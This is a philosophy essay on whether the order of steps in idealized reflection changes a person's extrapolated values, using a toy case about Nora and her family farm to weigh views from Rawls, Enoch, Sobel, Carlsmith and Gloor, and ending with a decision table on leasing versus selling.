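No study has shown whether order effects fade or grow over long reflection, because the experiments on order all measured people's judgments in one sitting. Suppose that two orders leave Nora's attachment to putting family first 0.1 apart, and that each later step multiplies the gap by the same factor. Experiments this short could not tell a factor of 0.9 from a factor of 1.05, but after thirty more steps the gap would be 0.1 × 0.9³⁰, or about 0.004, with the first factor and 0.1 × 1.05³⁰, or about 0.43, with the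 second.

The effect of order on Nora's judgments could fade or last. She would probably forget most of what first swayed her, and later arguments might correct it. But if she had adopted a principle to justify her early verdicts, she might use it to interpret every later case.

Horne and Livengood doubt that seeing one pair of dilemmas has a lasting effect on philosophers' beliefs. Schwitzgebel agrees, but says he is worried about instability, since the same philosopher may lean one way today and the other way next month. This is a good reply if the question is whether to trust a philosopher's intuitions, but it is weaker evidence that long reflection depends on order, because swings in both directions might cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out completely if Nora's values were whatever she held when she stopped, because the last few steps would still be affecting her. A designer could reduce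 this problem by letting her rest before recording her values, though rest won't remove a difference that has already become fixed.

### An experiment that would tell

A better experiment would give everyone the same long curriculum in randomized orders. It might have forty steps over six months, including arguments, rebuttals, difficult cases, factual reports and a few experiences, such as a week helping in a care home. The researchers would need to fix the content of each step, because if participants chose their own follow-up questions, people in different orders would learn different things. Some groups would take opposite sequences and others random ones, but every rebuttal would come after the argument it answers. Only half the participants would give verdicts along the way, since stating a verdict may make people more attached to it.

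The researchers would then measure everyone's values at the end, using new cases, general principles and a real choice, such as how to divide a sum of money between a relative and a charity. They would measure them again after three months without lessons. Finally, they would tell participants what values people taught in the other orders had ended up with, let them read essays by some of those people, and repeat the measurements immediately and a few months later.

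The last stage is important because nobody knows how learning about order effects would change them. Aaron Maltais raised the question in the discussion under *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*. Schwitzgebel thought it quite plausible that this knowledge would weaken the effects, but said it might also strengthen people's wish to be consistent and so make the effects larger. He added that even if philosophers' answers became stable, it might be for the wrong reasons.

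If the groups agreed at the end of the curriculum, order would look much less important than the short experiments suggest, at least for these steps. If they agreed only after the three months of rest, that would be a reason to pause before recording the results of reflection. If they agreed only after learning about the other orders, that would be a reason to include this information in every procedure, although it is another step and somebody has to decide how to present it. If they still disagreed, people would have reached different values that they were willing to keep after completing the same steps and learning that the order had made a difference.

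The experiment would need about 150 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 62% and 46%, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a gap of 5 percentage points, it would need more than 1,500 per group. The researchers would also have to recruit extra people to allow for dropouts, and check who was leaving. If people who disliked an early argument tended to quit, the remaining groups would differ for reasons unrelated to how order affects reflection.

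Even a very large experiment couldn't show what the other order would have done to a particular person. To find out about Nora herself, researchers would need something like Gloor's simulated copies, one for each order.

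## What authority extrapolated values keep without a neutral order

Suppose researchers could run those copies, and half wanted Nora to keep the farm while half wanted her to sell it. Whether this shows that something went wrong depends on whether the copies were looking for an answer that already existed or creating one by reflecting.

John Rawls drew a similar distinction between procedures in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His example of imperfect procedural justice is a criminal trial. The defendant either committed the crime or didn't, so there is an independent standard for the right verdict, but even a careful trial can convict an innocent person. His example of pure procedural justice is gambling. If people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, any resulting division of the money is fair, because there is no independent standard for the result to meet.

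### Reflection as a trial

If there is an independent truth about whether Nora should keep the farm, the best order of reflection is the one that finds it most reliably. Suppose that starting with the winter leads to the right answer 80% of the time, starting with the argument does so 70% of the time, and the two orders go wrong independently. They will agree 62% of the time, and will be right in about 90% of those cases. When they disagree, the order that starts with the winter will be right only about 63% of the time.

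Disagreement between orders is therefore evidence of error, and Nora should become less confident and look for the cause. Agreement is reassuring, but less so than you would expect from these figures, because the same person is likely to make some of the same mistakes in both orders. On this view, an order shouldn't be neutral in its effect, because a good order makes true conclusions more likely than false ones. But nobody can work out the 80% and the 70%, because there is no list of correct answers to check against.

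### Reflection as a bet

For the idealizing subjectivist, a result is right because the procedure of reflection produced it, so there is no independent right answer that an order could reach 80% of the time. But if the designer chose the order arbitrarily, say by following the alphabet, then the alphabet helped determine whether Nora should put her father first, and her values seem to be arbitrary too.

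Rawls says that people must actually carry out a pure procedure for its result to count. A gambler's winnings are also arbitrary, but they are his because the bets were actually made. Almost any distribution of money could have come about through some series of fair bets, and nobody can claim a neighbour's savings on the ground that he might have won them. Ideal reflection is hypothetical, and Nora could have reached either conclusion by an acceptable order, so the comparison with gambling does not show that either conclusion is hers.

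The bets also settle only who owns the money. A gambler who loses can admit the game was fair and still be worse off, because what is good for him doesn't depend on the game. But if the procedure determines what is good for Nora, she can't separate whether it is fair from whether its result is good for her.

### Enoch's watch

She could avoid the problem by giving up idealization and treating whatever she now values as good for her. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) criticizes a similar view about morality. If a person's disapproval is enough to make something wrong for her, she can't be mistaken, so she can't make moral progress and has no reason to reflect.

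In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argues that subjectivists can't justify idealization either. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check that her watch has a fresh battery, because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever her watch showed, she would have no reason to check, since any reading would be correct. Similarly, improving Nora's reflection makes sense if her attitudes track an independent truth about value, but it seems to have no purpose if they create the value.

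Subjectivists could defend idealization by saying that it gives more plausible results than people's actual desires do. Enoch replies that this is ad hoc, because many theories could be adjusted to give the same results. Subjectivists could also say that people already try to picture an option more fully when they aren't sure it is good for them. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this practice is that people implicitly believe in independent values, whether or not there are any. But he concedes that his argument is weaker against subjectivists who want to revise our ordinary idea of value by keeping the practice and dropping the belief behind it.

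Enoch's argument also applies to order. A designer who puts the winter first because it gives Nora a clearer view of what matters is assuming that what matters doesn't depend on her reflection, which the theory denies. If he puts it first because the other order would make her neglect her father, he has already decided what she should value. Revising our idea of value doesn't help him much, since ordinary practice includes advice to hear both sides but no rule about whether a winter like Nora's should come before the arguments.

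### Sobel's ice cream

Sobel defends idealization in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) on the grounds that it gives a person an accurate understanding of what her options would be like. If Nora wants the farm because she imagines long summer evenings and has forgotten the winters, then in a sense she doesn't want the actual farm. Correcting her picture requires facts about farming, but no independent facts about value.

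Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case toothpaste affects the first taste. They can do this without knowing which flavour she ought to prefer. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose idealization to get the answers they wanted, since nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want.

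This gives the subjectivist a way to criticize some orders. If Nora arrives at the farm straight after a quarrel with her father and remembers only his temper, the quarrel is like the toothpaste, and she should spend another winter there or start with something else. But in the toy example both versions of Nora may have an equally accurate picture of the farm and of what the money could do for strangers. They differ in how much they care about each, and accuracy doesn't determine which is right.

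Sobel admits that an adviser who remembers other lives may be unable to forecast some experiences accurately, such as a first kiss, and says that the idealization loses this justification to that extent. His argument is also about a person's own well-being. We understand what it means for Nora to find out what farming would be like, but it is less clear that her duties to strangers are like anything in this sense.

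Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which is again about how these theories privilege some of our responses over others. Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. For example, it is easier to justify ordering the steps of Nora's reflection to give her an accurate picture of her options than to form her character, but a winter spent caring for her father does both.

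Donald Hubin's proposal, which Sobel discusses, would make order matter less because it gives authority to what a person actually wants for its own sake and uses information only to find the means. Carlsmith's example of a mistake about means is Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot built by aliens. Whether Alfred learns this before or after anything else, he will stop taking the puppy to the park to make it happy. But the proposal gives Nora no way to settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. Carlsmith gives eight cases to show the appeal of idealization, and thinks Alfred's is basically the only one this straightforward. The others include resolving inconsistent intuitions and giving up a cause after realizing that you supported it to impress a friend.

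### Authority for what the orders share

If extrapolated values can't have authority as a whole, they might still have it wherever the acceptable orders agree. The case for this is strong. If every acceptable order leads Nora to make sure that somebody looks after her father, she can't dismiss that conclusion as an accident of what she heard first, and she doesn't have to decide which order is best.

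Agreement between idealized selves can be useful even when it doesn't identify a single best option. The two versions of Nora may disagree about keeping the farm and still agree that leasing it to a neighbour is better than letting the fields go to waste. Carlsmith suggests that a person might also reasonably think any of his idealized selves would create a better world than he would if he had to act without further reflection. Nora could then do well to follow either version of herself, even though they disagree.

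The usual objection is that the orders stop agreeing where Nora most needs help. Their agreement may also have a bad cause. Carlsmith imagines an idea so powerful that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. All the orders would then agree because the same idea had taken over in each. Someone who believes in independent values can call this a mistake, but it isn't clear that an idealizing subjectivist can. She could exclude orders that expose her to the idea, but she would need a reason to reject them other than the idea's effect on her values.

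### Values with blurred edges

Carlsmith also considers tolerating the indeterminacy. Some men are bald, even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. Many useful concepts have borderline cases like this, which are easy to find but tell us little. Nora's values may likewise be clear about cruelty and her father's safety but unclear about the farm. On this view, the sceptic about neutral orders has set a standard that hardly any concept meets.

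This seems right if the orders disagree about details. If 95 of 100 orders lead Nora to keep the farm, it would be pedantic to say that she has no values about it. It would also be odd to abandon reflection in favor of her present wishes, since they are no more precise.

The comparison is weaker when the orders are evenly divided. A borderline bald man has an intermediate amount of hair, and reasonable speakers hesitate over what to call him. The Noras at 0.7 and 0.3 don't hesitate, and neither is an intermediate case. Also, little usually depends on whether we call a man bald, and if we need a boundary for some purpose, we can draw one. Nora could draw a boundary through her values too, but she would then be deciding what to value, when she had hoped to find that out by reflecting.

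### Forming convictions early

Gloor thinks a person may be right to settle on a moral view before she has finished reflecting. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* compares the possible moral views to a landscape partly hidden by fog. When the fog clears, there may be a single mountain, in which case moral realism is true, or several, each standing for a complete and defensible moral view. If there are several, someone who already holds one of these views can keep it, even though she knows that others have chosen differently. Gloor compares her to a marathon runner, who needn't stop training just because sprinters have a different ideal of fitness.

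If he is right, Nora doesn't have to give up a firm conviction about family just because she would have reached a different one by reflecting in a different order. Many people would object that deferring to reflection is the safer bet. They would say that if all good ways of reflecting converge, she loses something by clinging to her present conviction, and if they don't, no result is better than any other, so she loses nothing by deferring.

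In an exchange with Carlsmith, Gloor rejects the second half of the wager. If the results don't converge and Nora already cares deeply about something, she could lose it in exchange for a fairly arbitrary outcome. Let p be the probability that reflection converges, g what she gains by deferring if it does, and c what she loses by deferring if it doesn't. Deferring is worthwhile when

p × g > (1 − p) × c.

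The wager assumes c is zero, so any chance of convergence is enough to justify deferring. If g is 10 and c is 5, she should defer only if p is more than 1/3. Gloor thinks g and c are comparable because a conviction matters to a person in the same way whether or not everyone else would come to share it. For someone with no firm views, c may be close to zero, and Gloor agrees that such a person should keep reflecting.

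Carlsmith replied that greater confidence plausibly favours more conservative kinds of reflection, which are unlikely to change a person's views drastically. But he could imagine people who are very uncertain of their values choosing conservative reflection too, and thought that conservatism might be reasonable in general.

The main objection is that early convictions give lasting influence to whatever Nora happened to hear first. Wei Dai raises a related worry in the discussion under Gloor's article. He is confused about many questions that seem relevant to morality, such as the nature of consciousness, and hopes to think of much better arguments eventually. He asks how it can be safe to form convictions before then, and what would stop him from changing his mind later unless he somehow made himself unable to respond to arguments.

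Gloor answers that a conviction is only a view someone is very confident she won't change, and that she can stay open to changing it by a process she endorses. This makes early convictions less dangerous, but they still depend on the order of reflection. He also sees nothing wrong with under-defined values if a person understands that she may end up with them. They become a problem if she would have reflected differently had she known, so Nora should at least learn that the order matters before she decides how far to defer.

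### Advisers without the last word

Carlsmith responds by no longer treating idealized selves as authorities. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Ruth Chang, he calls an ethics passive if people following it always try to conform to some external standard, and active if it leaves them some choices to make. Idealizing subjectivists tend to be passive, except that their standard is what they themselves would value under other conditions.

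He argues that a purely passive approach can be circular. Suppose Nora should do whatever she would do if she had full information, and one day she has it. She asks what she should do, and the answer is whatever she would do in this situation. But she would try to do what she should. At some point she has to choose, and learning more facts about herself won't settle the choice.

A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend would be free to reject this self and the process that produced it, because what someone would value under certain conditions is a fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith sometimes consults an imaginary ghost of himself that can see all of space and time, and he trusts it a good deal. He would gradually trust it less if it copied itself, altered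 its own mind and built a civilization he couldn't understand.

This makes order-dependence much less troubling. The Nora who started with the winter and the Nora who started with the argument are two advisers with different histories, so their disagreement isn't surprising. The actual Nora can ask each how she reached her view and discount whatever looks accidental. Neither adviser needs to have followed a neutral order, because the actual Nora makes the final decision.

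It also gives up much of what made idealizing subjectivism attractive. The theory was supposed to explain how Nora could be wrong about what to value. Carlsmith says the choices he has in mind are in a sense infallible, because they create a standard instead of trying to meet one. But when he imagines choosing between very different futures, he still hopes he isn't making a giant mistake, and he says he hasn't fully worked out how to reconcile the two. On his account, the theory mostly retains the claims that people can be wrong about how to get what they already value and that they can choose how far to trust various hypothetical selves. Nora's choice may also depend on what she heard most recently, so the order of events can influence her even without a designer.

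### An interim view

Dai suggested to Carlsmith that idealizing subjectivism might be a temporary view, useful until we understand what morality really is. He compared it to saying that a person should believe about mathematics whatever an idealized version of her would believe. We now have less circular accounts of mathematics, but that one might have been good to hold when people were more confused about the subject.

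Carlsmith once thought of the view in much this way, because it seemed to do reasonably well whichever theory was true. If there are independent values and idealized people always recognize them, Nora will find them by reflecting. If idealized people sometimes miss them, reflection is still her best chance of finding them. And if her idealized attitudes determine what is valuable, the view is correct. He became more doubtful because all three cases assume she has a well-defined procedure to follow. Dai remained more agnostic. He thinks it quite likely that some questions have answers humans aren't yet clever enough to find, so the lack of an answer is only weak evidence against a theory.

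If Nora holds the view provisionally, she can't be sure whether disagreement between orders shows that one of them led to a mistake or that her values are under-defined. She therefore has reason to record the orders and their results, in case someone later learns how to interpret them, and to avoid commitments that would make a better theory useless to her. The danger is that her convictions could settle in the meantime. If a new theory favours strangers, the Nora who ends at 0.7 may see that only as a reason to distrust it.

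### A fair order instead of a neutral one

An order of reflection might be fair even if it isn't neutral. It might be fair if people who expect different results from it could accept it beforehand, knowing its likely effects, and could challenge it afterwards.

According to the lecture handout *Robust realism* (2026), Enoch holds that when people's conflict rests on mere preferences, they should step back and accept an impartial solution, and that it is wrong for them to stand their ground. Factual disputes are different. Someone who knows a bridge is about to collapse needn't toss a coin with a friend who wants to drive across it. Similarly, Nora should use the more reliable order of reflection if there is one. Fairness matters more when no order is correct.

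Suppose Nora is willing to follow any order that her father and brother can agree on. Her father wants the winter first and her brother wants the argument first, and both know how she would respond. They could toss a coin, giving each an even chance. They would first have to agree on the list of steps, because her father could raise his chance to 2/3 by splitting the winter in two, and her brother would object.

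They could also divide the task as people divide a cake, where one person cuts and the other chooses. Her brother would write the timetable, and her father would then decide which step goes first. If the timetable contains only the two steps, her father puts the winter first and Nora ends at 0.7. Her brother does better if he adds a rest long enough to unsettle her first conviction, because she then ends at 0.5 whatever her father chooses. This rule gives him a reason to make the order matter less, which he wouldn't have with a coin toss. But he could also add a second argument for selling, so they would have to agree on the content first. And at 0.5 Nora would have no settled view about the farm, which neither man would count as a success.

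The right to challenge the result also has drawbacks. Suppose either man can demand that a copy of Nora go through the steps in reverse order, and the question counts as unsettled if the results differ. If the family sells the farm whenever the question is unsettled, her brother can get the sale he wants by challenging any order that favours her father.

Some people will deny that fairness should settle the matter. Enoch uses his principle to argue that morality isn't a matter of preference, because people who oppose a serious wrong aren't obliged to compromise with those who favour it. Nora's brother may think that strangers will die if the family keeps the money. He may then see no reason to let a coin toss decide whether they live, and the strangers haven't agreed to the procedure either.

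A fair order also can't do everything a neutral one was supposed to do. If the family has to make a joint decision, a procedure that everyone understood and accepted gives the loser less reason to complain, and that may be as much as they can expect. But treating Nora's father and brother fairly doesn't make an order's result good for Nora. Her values aren't something to be divided among her relatives, and when she reflects alone, there may be nobody else the order could treat unfairly.

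### Acting when the orders disagree

Someone who wants to act on extrapolated values should run several orders if she can. If one in five acceptable orders leads to a different answer, 14 orders chosen at random have about a 96% chance of including at least one that does. If only one in twenty does, she needs 59 for a 95% chance. She should also vary how the list divides the steps.

Nora can't do this properly without simulated copies. She can ask people who came to similar questions by another route, such as a cousin who left home before thinking about what she owed her parents. She can also write down what she thinks before and after each important step, and notice which changes last. The experiments on moral dilemmas give her some reason to look for order effects, but she can't learn from them how large her own would be.

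Then she should report the spread, not only the average. For instance, all 20 orders might lead her to make sure her father has care, while 13 lead her to keep the farm and 7 to sell it. If other reasonable lists of steps would change the 13 to as few as 9 or as many as 15, she should report that range too. An average attachment of 0.56 would hide both the agreement about her father and the division about the farm.

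She can act with more confidence where the orders agree, but where they disagree she should be more careful about choices she can't undo. Suppose she could lease the farm to a neighbour for three years before deciding, and that she rates her options as follows.

| Option | By the values that favour keeping | By the values that favour selling |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the farm | 10 | 0 |
| Sell it now | 0 | 10 |
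| Lease it for three years | 7 | 6 |

If she weights the two sets of values by the share of orders that lead to each, leasing is best when between about 36% and 67% of the orders favour keeping. With 13 orders out of 20, leasing scores 6.65 and keeping scores 6.5. With 15 out of 20, leasing scores 6.75 and keeping scores 7.5. This method assumes that the two sets of values share a scale, and that it is sensible to weight a value by the number of orders leading to it. A rougher argument for leasing needs neither assumption. Both versions of Nora find leasing tolerable, and it leaves either of them able to get most of what she wants later.

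Even this kind of caution can favour one side. A lease keeps the land in the family for three more years, while the people the money would have helped must wait. If the money would have bought malaria nets, some of them may die before the lease ends.
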